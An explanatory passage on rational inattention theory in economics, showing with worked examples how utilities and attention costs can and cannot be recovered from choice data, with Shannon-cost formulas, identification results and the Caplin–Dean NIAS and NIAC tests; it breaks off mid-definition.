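# Recovering utilities and attention costs from the choices of rationally inattentive people

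## The model of costly attention and the data it is tested on

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people choose when information is available but takes effort to absorb. A rationally inattentive person decides what to learn by weighing the benefit of choosing better against the cost of learning, then takes whichever option looks best. People who economise on attention make mistakes, so their choices reflect both what they wanted and how much attention they gave. Economists who infer values from choices and designers of algorithms that learn human preferences from behaviour both have to separate the two.

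Suppose a shopper chooses between two phone plans with identical coverage and signs up for the more expensive one. She may like the company, or she may never have checked the prices. Her purchase alone can't tell us which, but her response to a change can. If the shop prints the prices in large type, a shopper who overlooked them will switch, while one who likes the company will keep her plan.

*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak 1959, published in a 1960 volume) described this difficulty early on. Block and Marschak imagined a man who, offered the same two objects, sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. He may have trouble perceiving what the objects are like, or he may know exactly and find them almost equally desirable. They called the two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and thought that separating them might matter for predicting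 what people do when one changes and the other stays fixed. They conceded that their own data, the probability of choosing each option from every possible set, could not separate the two.

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, starts a review of the whole field from that passage. Caplin argues that ordinary choice data mix utility with perception, and that no analysis of those data can fully separate the two. Someone who takes an orange when an apple was also on offer has shown a preference for oranges only if they noticed the apple. Caplin proposes collecting richer data, and knowing which data to collect requires a model of what the chooser is doing.

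### States, signals and the value of looking

An example from *Rational Inattention Lecture 1* (Dean, 2022) illustrates most of the model's terms. A firm must set a price without knowing whether demand is good, medium or bad. The level of demand is the *state*, the fact that determines what each option is worth and that the chooser does not know at the start. The probabilities the firm initially assigns to the states are its *prior*. The prices it can choose form its *menu*, the set of options available in one decision problem.

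| Demand | Prior | Profit at high price | Profit at middle price | Profit at low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/6 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −10 | −3 | −1 |

The middle price is best on the prior alone, with an expected profit of 1/2. Suppose the firm now runs market research that ends in one of two reports. The report is always encouraging when demand is good, always discouraging when demand is bad, and equally likely to be either when demand is medium. Each report is a *signal*, and the list of probabilities for each signal in each state is an *information structure*.

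Bayes' rule turns a signal into a *posterior*, the firm's probabilities after learning. After an encouraging report, the firm assigns probability 2/5 to good demand, 3/5 to medium demand and 0 to bad demand. It then sets the high price and expects to earn 23/5. After a discouraging report, it sets the low price and expects to lose 1/7. Encouraging reports arrive 5 times in 12, so the firm expects 11/6 overall, 4/3 more than without the research. It should buy the research at any price below 4/3. That figure depends on the menu, because a firm that could charge only the middle price would gain nothing from the same reports.

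A firm can buy market research. Rational inattention also treats skimming a contract or glancing at a label as acquiring information at a cost, but this happens inside a person's head, where nobody else sees the signal and no money is paid.

The statistician David Blackwell defined one information structure as more informative than another if adding noise to its signals can reproduce the other. For example, if an assistant reads the firm's report and passes on the wrong verdict one time in ten, whatever the true state, a firm that hears only the assistant has a less informative structure. Economists call this structure a garbling of the original. By Blackwell's theorem, one structure is more informative than another in this sense exactly when it is worth at least as much as the other in every menu, whatever the payoffs.

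Many pairs of information structures have no Blackwell ranking. For example, research that detects bad demand perfectly but cannot tell good from medium has no ranking against research that detects good demand perfectly but cannot tell medium from bad. Which one a firm prefers depends on its payoffs, and which one takes more effort is an open question. A theory of attention therefore also needs an *attention cost*, the utility a chooser gives up to obtain a given structure.

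### The chooser's problem

The chooser picks an information structure and a rule for acting on its signals. In symbols, the problem is to maximise

Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_s π(s|ω) u(a(s), ω) − K(π)

where μ(ω) is the prior probability of state ω, π(s|ω) is the probability of signal s in that state, a(s) is the option the chooser takes after signal s, u is the payoff, and K(π) is the attention cost. The double sum is the expected payoff. Caplin notes that the set-up is broad enough to include the older economics of search, in which a buyer pays a fixed amount to discover each shop's price. It does assume that the cost simply subtracts from the payoff, and Dean warns students that this is a real restriction.

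The theory is testable because a person who behaves optimally never distinguishes between two signals that lead to the same option. Doing so would add to the attention cost without changing the choice. Each chosen option therefore corresponds to exactly one signal, so an observer who knows how often the person takes each option in each state also knows the information structure.

### Entropy and mutual information

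To get predictions about particular choices, one has to say what K is. Most of the literature uses a measure from communications engineering. The *entropy* of a belief p is

H(p) = −Σ_ω p(ω) log p(ω)

and it measures uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is certain of the state and log M for someone who considers M states equally likely. With two equally likely states and natural logarithms, that comes to 0.69. The *mutual information* between state and signal is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, or how much uncertainty the chooser expects to get rid of.

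*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) brought this measure into economics as a limit on how much information people can take in. In the model, a person's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. The person can learn about anything, as long as the mutual information stays under the cap. Sims was interested in macroeconomics, where the cap had much the same effect as the adjustment costs that economists had been using to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news.

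Later work mostly replaced the cap with a cost. Caplin credits Michael Woodford with making this change in 2009. Under the *Shannon cost*, each unit of mutual information costs λ, and the chooser acquires as much as is worth that cost. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay give a practical interpretation. If a person learns by asking any yes-or-no questions they like, each at a fixed cost, then the Shannon cost is proportional to the number of questions they expect to ask.

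People cannot always ask any question they like. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out in their survey *Rational Inattention* that telling 49 balls from 51 by eye is much harder than telling 10 from 90, yet the Shannon cost treats the two tasks alike. Economists have proposed other attention costs for such cases. Caplin defends the Shannon cost as a remarkably simple place to start, without claiming that it is true.

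### The Matějka–McKay formula

Matějka and McKay worked out what a chooser with the Shannon cost does when picking from a list of options. Because each chosen option goes with one signal, the whole problem can run on choice probabilities. Write P(i|ω) for the probability of choosing option i in state ω, and P(i) for the average of that probability over states, weighted by the prior. Mutual information is symmetric, as Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, use in their restatement of the model, so one can compute it from these probabilities directly:

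I = Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_i P(i|ω) log[P(i|ω) / P(i)]

Now let the chooser raise the probability of option i in state ω slightly. Per unit of prior probability, the change brings in u(i, ω) and costs λ log[P(i|ω)/P(i)]. If the difference between gain and cost were larger for one chosen option than for another in the same state, the chooser could do better by shifting some probability across. At the optimum the difference is the same for all of them, and rearranging gives

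P(i|ω) = P(i) exp(u(i, ω)/λ) / Σ_j P(j) exp(u(j, ω)/λ)

So the probability of choosing an option in a given state is proportional to its average choice probability times exp(payoff/λ). When the options look alike beforehand, the averages are equal and cancel, which leaves the multinomial logit. This model is widely used in applied work on discrete choice, and its two-option version goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The logit is usually derived instead from a *random utility model*, in which choosers know their payoffs perfectly and their choices look random only to the analyst.

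In a simple task, two states are equally likely, and a person with λ = 5 earns 10 for naming the right one and nothing otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the two answers in advance, so each has an average probability of one half, and the chance of a correct answer is exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or 88%.

Guessing without learning anything about the state earns 5 on average and costs nothing. Learning the state for certain earns 10 but costs 5 × 0.69 in attention, which leaves about 6.5. Learning enough to be right 88% of the time earns 8.8 on average and costs 1.6, which leaves about 7.2. The person still chooses wrongly 12% of the time. These choices are mistakes in the sense that the person would change them if told the state, but no other plan would have left the person better off on average.

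| | Reward 5 | Reward 10 | Reward 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2.5 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| λ = 5 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| λ = 10 | 62% | 73% | 88% |

Accuracy rises along each row and falls down each column, and it depends only on the reward divided by λ. Matějka and McKay state the general rule that multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect on behaviour as dividing λ by that constant. Under Sims's original cap, by contrast, a person whose capacity allowed 88% accuracy would stay at 88% whether the reward was 5 or 20, because they could not increase their attention.

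### Why some options are never chosen

The formula is less explicit than it looks. The average probabilities on its right-hand side are averages of the very probabilities it is supposed to deliver, so they are part of the chooser's plan and one has to solve for them. Matějka and McKay show that they maximise

Σ_ω μ(ω) λ log[Σ_j P(j) exp(u(j, ω)/λ)]

over all ways of dividing a total probability of one among the options. In general no closed-form solution exists, though computing one is usually easy.

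Suppose the reward stays at 10 and λ at 5, but the first state now has a prior probability of 70%. Averaged over both states, the person names the first state 76% of the time and the second 24%. The person is now right 96% of the time when the first state holds but only 70% of the time when the second does. Overall accuracy is still 88%.

An analyst who ignored attention could badly misjudge the person's preferences from these data. In the formula, an average probability P(i) has exactly the effect of adding λ log P(i) to the option's payoff in every state. If the analyst fitted an ordinary logit with the right λ, they would wrongly conclude that the person enjoys naming the first state for its own sake, by 5.8 units on top of the reward. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same effect in hiring. An employer who expects good applicants from some group behaves as if every applicant from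 that group were worth a fixed amount more than their real quality.

Push the prior up to 90% and the person stops looking altogether. Naming the likelier state without any effort is right nine times in ten, and the attention needed to catch the exception costs more than it brings in. The second answer then has a probability of exactly zero in both states. Caplin gives the condition that settles which options survive. For each option i, compute

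Σ_ω μ(ω) exp(u(i, ω)/λ) / Σ_j P(j) exp(u(j, ω)/λ)

The result must equal one for every option the person ever chooses and cannot exceed one for the rest. With the 90% prior, it is 0.86 for the second answer, which the person never gives. With an 80% prior, and still assuming the person never gives that answer, it is about 1.6, so ignoring the answer would be a mistake and the person goes back to looking.

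An option that is worse than some other option in every state is never chosen. A good option may also never be chosen if it is seldom the best one. Kristensen and Zhu contrast this with most random utility models, in which every option has some chance of being chosen. They warn that once some options have zero probability, choice probabilities carry very little information about payoffs and costs. An option nobody chooses may have low payoffs, or it may just not be worth investigating.

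Solving for the averages also answers an old objection to the logit. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that if travellers split evenly between a train and a bus, the logit implies that adding a second bus that differs only in colour cuts the train's share to a third. Rationally inattentive travellers who know that the buses are otherwise identical have no reason to tell them apart, so the train keeps its half and the buses share the rest.

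### Data that record the state

The formula describes choices in each state, but ordinary choice records don't include the state. Dean distinguishes three increasingly detailed kinds of data. Standard choice data list what a person chose from each menu. Stochastic choice data give the probability of choosing each option from each menu. *State-dependent choice data* give that probability for each state as well.

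Laboratories can produce such data easily. In a task that Dean describes, a subject looks at 100 coloured balls, knowing that either 49 or 51 of them are red, and earns a reward for picking the option that matches. There is no time limit, so the subject can trade effort against money. The experimenter knows the number of red balls, repeats the choice some 50 times, and estimates how often the subject picks each option in each state. Psychologists used this method long before economists did. Caplin traces it to Ernst Weber, who in 1834 randomly placed the heavier of two weights in a person's left or right hand and asked which was heavier.

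The prior is harder to determine outside the laboratory. Caplin cites a study of supermarket scanner records that treats prices as the state, uses the observed distribution of prices as the shoppers' prior, and takes the choice probabilities from demand at each price. This works if shoppers' expectations match the actual distribution of prices, which is a substantial assumption.

Given the prior, Bayes' rule converts state-dependent choice data into *revealed posteriors*, the probability of each state given the option chosen. In the task with the 70% prior, the revealed posterior for either answer assigns 88% probability to the state the person named. A real subject may, contrary to the theory, give the same answer after two different signals. Dean shows that the information structure recovered from the data is then a garbling of the true one, so the analyst may underestimate what the subject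 knew but cannot overestimate it.

### Point and set identification

A quantity is *point identified* if unlimited data would determine its exact value, and *set identified* if unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. Identification is separate from how precisely a finite sample measures the quantity. It also depends on assumptions, and the assumption here is that the person has a Shannon cost.

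When the two states are equally likely and the reward is known to be worth 10, only λ = 5 produces an accuracy of 88%, so λ is point identified. If one state has a prior probability of 90% and the person always names it, λ is only set identified, because any value above about 4.6 produces the same behaviour. Repeating the task would not narrow that range. If the analyst does not know what a right answer is worth to the person, the 88% accuracy identifies only the ratio of the reward to λ. A reward of 10 with λ = 5 fits as well as a reward of 20 with λ = 10.

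## What a single set of choices leaves undetermined

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a commuter takes her umbrella on 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. She leaves home before any rain starts, but she can look at the sky or read a forecast. An analyst who knows these frequencies wants to work out how much she minds getting wet and how much effort it takes her to find out about the weather.

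The state is the weather, wet (state 1) or dry (state 2), and option a is taking the umbrella. If the commuter has a Shannon cost, the Matějka–McKay formula gives part of the answer. She takes the umbrella on half of all days, so the average probabilities cancel. Her odds of taking it on a wet day, 4 to 1, then equal exp(payoff difference/λ). The umbrella is therefore worth λ log 4, or 1.39λ, more to her than going without on a wet day, and 1.39λ less on a dry day.

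Her stakes are 1.39 if λ is 1 and 13.9 if λ is 10. She may barely mind the rain and find the forecast easy to check, or she may hate the rain and find checking a chore. Both descriptions fit her choices exactly, so watching her for another thousand days would not show which is right.

### From choices back to payoffs

The same calculation works for any menu. Dividing the formula for option i by the formula for option j and taking logarithms gives

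u(i, ω) − u(j, ω) = λ [log(P(i|ω)/P(j|ω)) − log(P(i)/P(j))]

The first logarithm measures how strongly the person favours i over j in state ω, and the second how strongly they favour i on average. Under the Shannon cost, only the difference between the two reflects payoffs in that state.

In the earlier task with a reward of 10, λ = 5 and a 70% prior on the first state, the log odds of naming that state are 3.17 when it holds and −0.83 when it does not. Subtracting the average log odds of 1.17 leaves 2 and −2. Multiplying these by λ gives 10 and −10, which recovers the reward of 10 in both states. The subtraction removes the 5.8 units by which an ordinary logit overstated the value of the first answer.

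The inversion works only for options that the person sometimes chooses, because zero has no logarithm.

### The scale and the level

The inversion leaves two things undetermined. The first is the scale, because multiplying λ and every payoff by the same number changes no choice. The choices still determine the ratios between these quantities. For example, the commuter's attention costs her 0.19λ a day, which is 14% of what a wrong decision costs her whatever λ is, but the analyst cannot tell whether either cost is large.

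The other is a constant added to every payoff in a given state. Choices on wet days depend on the difference between the payoffs from having an umbrella and not having one, so adding 100 to both doesn't change them. The commuter would make the same choices whether she loves wet days or finds them miserable even under an umbrella. Her choices also can't show whether she is better off with an umbrella on a wet day or on a dry one, since she never chooses between the two. The constant doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, but it matters for measuring how well off she is.

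Rewarding people in known units fixes the scale, just as knowing that the reward was worth 10 fixed λ at 5 in the earlier task. In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) describe two ways experimenters do this. Some pay money and assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to the subject. Others give "probability points", which raise the chance of winning a fixed prize. This method doesn't need the assumption about money, because a person who maximises expected utility values every percentage point equally, whatever their attitude to risk.

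Outside the laboratory, an analyst can sometimes measure the stakes by observing a decision that requires no learning. Suppose the commuter can see that it is raining and will pay up to $3 to borrow an umbrella. If dollars measure her utility, λ is 3/1.39, or about $2.16. That value also implies that she would pay up to $3 to avoid carrying an umbrella on a dry day, which the analyst could check in the same way.

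Even an analyst who knows the stakes learns little about the shape of the attention cost from one menu. Matějka and McKay note that behaviour in a single problem depends only on the marginal cost of information at the optimum. A commuter with a fixed cap on mutual information, as in Sims's original model, could therefore produce the same 80%. So could one whose attention cost is 2.31 times the expected squared distance between her posterior probability of rain and one half. This cost is *posterior-separable*, meaning it is the expected value of a convex function of the posterior. The Shannon cost is also posterior-separable, but with a different function.

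| Attention cost | Accuracy with stakes of 1.39 | Accuracy with stakes of 2.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, λ = 1 | 80% | 94% |
| Fixed cap on mutual information | 80% | 80% |
| Quadratic | 80% | 100% |

Doubling the stakes separates the three costs, but that takes a second decision problem.

### Indifference with free attention

As λ shrinks towards zero, the commuter's stakes shrink too. At zero, she does not care whether she has an umbrella and information costs her nothing, so every plan is equally good, including the one she follows.

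This explanation fits any data. If she took the umbrella on 30% of wet days and 60% of dry ones, or did something different with every menu, her choices would still be optimal, because the explanation makes all the options worth the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives this as the trivial solution to the problem of recovering payoffs and attention costs together. Krishnamurthy's main interest is in radars and other sensors that adapt how they gather information, where an observer tries to infer the sensor's objective from its actions.

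Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour that the analyst assumes to be optimal, and it has the same problem even without an attention cost. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with the observation that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. It proposes observing the same agent in several environments that the learner picks, much as an economist would vary the menu.

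Researchers usually rule out the trivial solution by assumption. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, require that at least one choice be strictly better than some alternative, given what the person had learned. Krishnamurthy requires the inequalities that describe optimal choice to hold with some margin. Neither requirement fixes the scale, because multiplying all payoffs and costs by a large number multiplies the margin too. A commuter with stakes of 0.00139 and λ = 0.001 has strict preferences, but she makes the same umbrella choices as a commuter who hates the rain and has a proportionally larger λ.

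### What a known cost rules out in one menu

Psychologists or engineers might someday measure attention costs directly. Lipnowski and Ravid ask what an analyst could do with that knowledge. The analyst knows the attention cost exactly, including its scale, but nothing about payoffs. Which choices from a single menu would show that the cost was wrong?

If the utility function is unknown, almost no pattern of choice probabilities that the person could produce at finite cost can be ruled out, according to Lipnowski and Ravid's Proposition 1. For any such pattern, some utility function makes an arbitrarily close pattern optimal. The cost function only has to be convex and must not fall as information improves, and Lipnowski and Ravid show that these two conditions are essentially without loss of generality.

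The commuter's case shows why. Her behaviour consists of two numbers, the probability that she takes the umbrella on a wet day and the probability that she takes it on a dry day, so each pattern of behaviour is a point in a square. Plotting the cost of the least attention that could produce each pattern gives a curved surface above the square. The surface is at zero along the diagonal, where she is equally likely to take the umbrella in either weather, and rises towards the two corners where her choice reveals the weather perfectly.

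Her expected payoff is a plane over the same square, and its tilt depends on her utility. She picks the point where the plane is highest relative to the surface, and there the two have the same slope. At 80% and 20%, the surface rises by 0.69λ per unit of probability in the wet-day direction. Because half of all days are wet, the plane rises by half the wet-day payoff difference per unit, so the slopes match when that difference is 1.39λ. An analyst who is free to choose the tilt can make the plane's slope match the surface's at any point inside the square.

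This can fail when some choice probabilities are zero. With a Shannon cost, no finite payoffs make it optimal to take the umbrella on 80% of wet days and never on a dry one, because the cost surface becomes infinitely steep as the chance of taking it on a dry day approaches zero. But some payoffs make it optimal to take it on 80% of wet days and one dry day in a million, and no finite sample could tell the two patterns apart.

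Indifference might seem to be doing the work again. If attention were free, the only utilities that could explain the commuter's 80% and 20% would be those that make her indifferent, and an analyst who excluded them would have a real test. Lipnowski and Ravid's Theorem 1 removes this escape. Under three assumptions, a pattern that is the *only* optimal one for some utility lies arbitrarily close to every feasible pattern:

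- More information always costs strictly more.
- There are at least as many states as options.
- The range of feasible behaviour is wide enough that, around some pattern, the person can change their choice probabilities a little in any direction at finite cost. Having access to a signal that occasionally reveals the state would be enough, and the Shannon cost also qualifies.

The assumption about states is less obvious than the other two. With two states and three options, each posterior is just the probability of the first state, so the three revealed posteriors lie on a line. The person can reach the same average belief with different mixtures of the three, and under a posterior-separable cost, the expected payoff minus the cost is linear in the mixture's weights. So if one plan that uses all three options is optimal, others are too. With at least as many states as options, most patterns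 don't allow this substitution. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that an optimal pattern is the only optimal one when no option's choice probabilities across states are a weighted combination of the others'.

Their result also limits what a theorist can build into an attention cost. A person who has trouble telling 49 red balls from 51 should behave similarly in the two cases. Stephen Morris and Ming Yang proposed modelling such people with costs under which choice probabilities never jump as the state changes gradually. Lipnowski and Ravid show that a cost guarantees this for every utility only if it makes all plans with jumps impossible. If a jump has a finite cost, some payoffs make it worthwhile. When payoffs are bounded, a weaker condition is enough, in which the cost of a jump is finite but infinitely steep.

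### How a little knowledge of payoffs helps

These results allow any payoff for each option in each state. Analysts often know something about these payoffs, and even a modest restriction on them produces a test.

Suppose the commuter takes her umbrella on 80% of wet days and 40% of dry ones, or 60% of all days. The inversion then implies that the right choice is worth 0.98λ more to her than the wrong one on wet days and 0.81λ more on dry days. If payoffs are unrestricted, this means that getting wet bothers her more than carrying an umbrella for nothing. In a laboratory task that pays the same for a right answer in both states, the same data would contradict the Shannon cost at every value of λ.

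Matějka and McKay find similar restrictions when options share consequences. Their example has three options, whose prizes depend on the state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | mug | pen | nothing |
| Option 2 | mug | pen | pen |
| Option 3 | nothing | t-shirt | t-shirt |

Options 1 and 2 both give a mug in state 1 and a pen in state 2, so the payoff difference between them is zero in both states. By the inversion, the ratio of their choice probabilities in each state must equal the ratio of their averages. If the person picks option 1 twice as often as option 2 when both give a mug, they must also do so when both give a pen. Likewise, the ratio of the choice probabilities of options 2 and 3 must be the same in states 2 and 3, where the choice is between a pen and a t-shirt. An analyst can check both predictions without knowing λ, the prior, or whether the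 person likes pens.

The assumption that a pen is worth the same in every state does the work here. It would be a poor assumption for umbrellas.

### Predicting choices from smaller menus

A known cost is much more useful for predicting choices from other menus. Lipnowski and Ravid illustrate this with three options, x, y and z, and three equally likely states. The person chooses from the full menu as follows.

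| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| State 2 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| State 3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Each option has an average probability of one third, so the averages cancel. Under the Shannon cost, x is worth λ log 2 less than the other two options in state 1, as is y in state 2 and z in state 3. If z is removed, the person should prefer y to x in state 1 and x to y in state 2, by the same amount, and have no preference in state 3. The two remaining options look equally good beforehand, so the formula predicts that the person chooses x with probability 1/3 in state 1, 2/3 in state 2 and 1/2 in state 3. This prediction can be made without knowing λ, because only the ratio of payoffs to λ affects choice.

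The example is symmetric, and an ordinary logit would make the same prediction by dropping z and scaling up the remaining probabilities. The two theories make different predictions when the options are less alike. In the next table, the three states are again equally likely, and the last two columns give the predicted probability of choosing x when z is no longer available.

| | x, full menu | y, full menu | z, full menu | x without z, Shannon cost | x without z, ordinary logit |
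|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 88% | 67% |
| State 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 64% | 33% |
| State 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 92% | 75% |

The inversion implies that x is worth 0.51λ more than y in state 1, 0.92λ more in state 3, and 0.88λ less in state 2. When z was available, the person mostly chose it in state 3 and chose mainly between x and y in states 1 and 2. Without z, x is the better choice in two of the three states, so the person chooses it most of the time and acquires only about a quarter as much information as before. In state 2, where x is worse, they now choose it 64% of the time. The logit does not predict this because it holds the person's attention fixed.

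Lipnowski and Ravid's Theorem 2 extends this kind of prediction far beyond the Shannon cost. It adds three assumptions to those of Theorem 1: every information structure with finitely many signals has a finite cost, the cost is smooth, and it is infinitely steep wherever a posterior completely rules out a state. Under these assumptions, every pattern of choice from the full menu can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one that determines what the person will do in every smaller menu.

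Smoothness here means that small changes to an information structure change its cost as they would under some posterior-separable cost, and that the function behind that posterior-separable cost has a well-defined slope at each posterior. In the picture of the plane and the surface, a smooth surface has only one tangent plane at each interior point, so the choices fix the payoffs up to a constant in each state. Where the surface has a crease, many planes can rest on it. Each plane represents a different utility, and these utilities may imply different choices once an option is removed. For example, a cost equal to the larger of two posterior-separable costs can have a crease where the two are equal.

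The steepness assumption means that stopping slightly short of complete certainty saves so much effort that nobody ever rules out a state entirely. A person who chooses an option at all therefore chooses it at least occasionally in every state, so the inversion yields payoff differences instead of inequalities. The Shannon cost meets all these conditions.

Recovering the payoffs would not determine choices from smaller menus if the person were often indifferent between several optimal plans. Lipnowski and Ravid show that such indifference arises only for a negligible set of utilities. With finitely many states, utilities drawn at random from any smooth distribution would give a single optimal pattern of choice with probability one. The prediction works only from large menus to smaller ones, because choices between x and y carry no information about the payoffs of z.

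### A test across menus

An analyst who has data from several menus can use the predictions to test whether one utility function, together with a proposed attention cost, explains all the data.

For the Shannon cost, compute for every menu B, option i and state ω the quantity

f(i, B, ω) = λ log[P_B(i|ω)/P_B(i)]

where the subscript marks probabilities observed in menu B. By the inversion, this is the payoff of option i in that state plus a constant that depends on the menu and the state. The constants drop out of comparisons within one menu. If x beats y by some amount in one menu, it must beat y by the same amount in any other.

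Comparisons can also be chained across several menus. Choices from one menu may reveal the difference in utility between x and y, choices from another the difference between y and z, and choices from a third the difference between z and x. These three differences form a loop and must sum to zero. Lipnowski and Ravid compare payoffs to voltages in an electrical circuit, where the differences around any closed loop also sum to zero. They prove that when people choose every available option with positive probability in every state, the data fit the proposed cost and a single utility exactly when the differences around every such loop sum to zero. The result applies to any smooth, finite cost, with a different formula for f.

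Their own example has data from {x, y, z}, {x, y} and {y, z}. The choices from the full menu are those with fifths in the table above, and the choices from the pairs match the Shannon predictions. In state 1, the pair {x, y} gives

f(x) − f(y) = λ log[(1/3)/(1/2)] − λ log[(2/3)/(1/2)] = −λ log 2

In the full menu, x is also behind y by λ log 2, so the loop that compares x with y in one menu and y with x in the other sums to zero. The data contain three simple loops, but any two of them imply the third. Two loops in each of three states give six equations, and all six hold. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that a smaller set of loops would not be enough in general, because some inconsistent data would pass.

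A person who followed the ordinary logit in the asymmetric example would fail. In state 1, their choices would put x ahead of y by 0.51λ when choosing from the full menu but by only 0.36λ when choosing from {x, y}.

The test can also reject other attention costs. If the cost were the square of mutual information, each further unit of information would add more to the cost than the last. In Lipnowski and Ravid's data, the person acquires 0.044 units from the full menu and 0.038 from either pair. The same log ratio would therefore imply a payoff difference about 16% larger in the full menu than in a pair, and the loop would not close. They show that every power of mutual information above one fails the test in this way.

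Some alternatives to the Shannon cost also fit the example data, though. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proposed a cost with a separate coefficient for distinguishing each state from every other state. It fits the data if and only if the coefficient for telling state 1 from state 2 is the same whichever of them is true, and likewise for the other pairs. Data that pass the test for the Shannon cost therefore do not establish that the cost is Shannon.

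The test also does not identify λ. λ multiplies every term, so if the sum is zero for one value of λ, it is zero for every value. More menus help to determine the shape of the cost and the relative payoffs, but fixing the scale requires information from outside the choice data.

The requirement that people sometimes choose every option in every state is also a limitation. Inconsistent data can pass the test if people never choose some of the available options, and consistent data can fail it if they choose an option in some states but never in others.

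### What each kind of knowledge makes recoverable

When the analyst knows the payoffs and wants the attention cost, one menu gives only the marginal cost already described. Caplin and Dean show that choices from several menus put upper and lower bounds on the difference in cost between the information structures a person used, and that more menus can tighten the bounds. Richer data can determine the whole cost function. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (De Oliveira and Mensch, 2025) restates a 2017 result that, once utility is fixed, a person's ranking of all possible menus before learning anything determines a unique attention cost. The cost is unique among convex costs that are zero for learning nothing and never fall as information improves.

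When neither payoffs nor attention costs are known, choices from one menu are useless for recovering them. Choices from several menus can still refute the theory if the analyst knows which prizes the options share. In an example from Caplin and Dean, option a gives prize X in state 1 and prize Y in state 2, option b gives the reverse, and option c always gives X. Offered all three, a person takes a in state 1 and b in state 2, and so always gets X. Offered only a and b, the same person always takes a.

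If the person is not indifferent between the prizes, no utility and attention cost explain both choices. The first choice shows that the person prefers X. Since c would have delivered X with no attention, identifying the state must have had no attention cost. The person could then have got X every time from the smaller menu too, but got Y in state 2. Caplin and Dean generalise this reasoning into two conditions, NIAS and NIAC, that any choices produced by costly attention must satisfy.

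Analysts of market data can also use variation from outside the menu, in observed variables that change only payoffs (payoff shifters) or only the attention cost (cost shifters). *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) gives conditions under which these shifters identify both tastes and the unit cost of information.

The table assumes state-dependent choice data without such shifters, and counts payoffs as known only if the analyst knows their scale.

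| What the analyst knows | From one menu | From several menus |
|---|---|---|
| Utility only | The marginal cost of information, or λ if the cost is Shannon and the person pays attention | Bounds on cost differences; the whole cost function if the data include a ranking of all menus |
| Attention cost only | With a smooth cost, payoff differences between chosen options in each state; almost no test of the cost | The same differences, a test for one common utility, and often exact predictions for smaller menus |
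| Both | Nothing left to recover; almost always a single prediction, which the data can contradict | A prediction of this kind for every menu |
| Neither | Nothing, since any data fit; assuming a Shannon cost gives payoff differences divided by λ | Tests of the theory if options share known prizes and indifference is ruled out; assuming a Shannon cost gives a test of that cost, but never the scale |

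## Testing whether choices fit costly attention at all

An analyst who proposes a particular attention cost can check it against choices from several menus. If the cost fails, a different one might still fit. Caplin and Dean therefore asked whether *any* attention cost, however odd, would make a person's choices optimal. Their test, published in 2015, assumes that the analyst knows the payoffs and the prior. It has four steps:

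1. Offer the person several menus and record state-dependent choice data for each.
2. Compute the revealed posterior for every option the person chose.
3. Check within each menu that every chosen option was the best one at its revealed posterior. This is the condition called No Improving Action Switches, or NIAS.
4. Check across menus that exchanging information structures would not have raised the total payoff. This is No Improving Attention Cycles, or NIAC.

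### Checking the choice of option

NIAS requires that for every option a the person sometimes chooses from menu A, and every other option b in that menu,

Σ_ω μ(ω) P_A(a|ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0

The sum covers all the occasions on which the person took a. If it is negative, the person would have earned more by taking b on all of them.

Dean gives an example in which a screen shows either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Option a pays 20 if there are 49, and option b pays 10 if there are 51. A subject chooses option a in half of the rounds with 49 red balls and a third of the rounds with 51. When the subject chooses b, the probability of 49 red balls is 3/7. Option a is then worth 8.6 on average and option b only 5.7, so the data fail the test. The subject earns an average of 8.3 per round, but would have earned 10 by always choosing a without looking.

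NIAS does not depend on how people acquire information. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) showed that it characterises the choices of anyone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, whatever information they have. Many psychological theories of perception, in which people receive signals they cannot control, also imply NIAS. Choices that violate it therefore count against all of these theories, unless the analyst has the payoffs or the prior wrong.

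### Checking the choice of attention

NIAC compares menus using G(A, π), the highest expected payoff that information structure π allows in menu A before subtracting any attention cost. Caplin and Dean illustrate the condition with two equally likely states and two menus. In menu A, one option pays 10 in state 1, the other pays 20 in state 2, and each pays nothing otherwise. Menu B is the same except that the second option pays 10. In either state, a person picks the right option two times in three from menu A and three times in four from menu B.

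| | Payoff with 2/3 accuracy | Payoff with 3/4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 10 (observed) | 11.25 |
| Menu B | 6.67 | 7.5 (observed) |

The observed payoffs add up to 17.5. If the person had used the more accurate structure in menu A and the less accurate one in menu B, the total would have been 17.92.

No attention cost can explain these choices. In menu A, the person passed up a gain of 1.25 from the more accurate structure, so its attention cost must be at least 1.25 higher than the other's. In menu B, the person chose the more accurate structure for a gain of 0.83, so its attention cost can be at most 0.83 higher.

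In general, NIAC requires that for every sequence of menus A₁, …, A_J with revealed information structures π₁, …, π_J,

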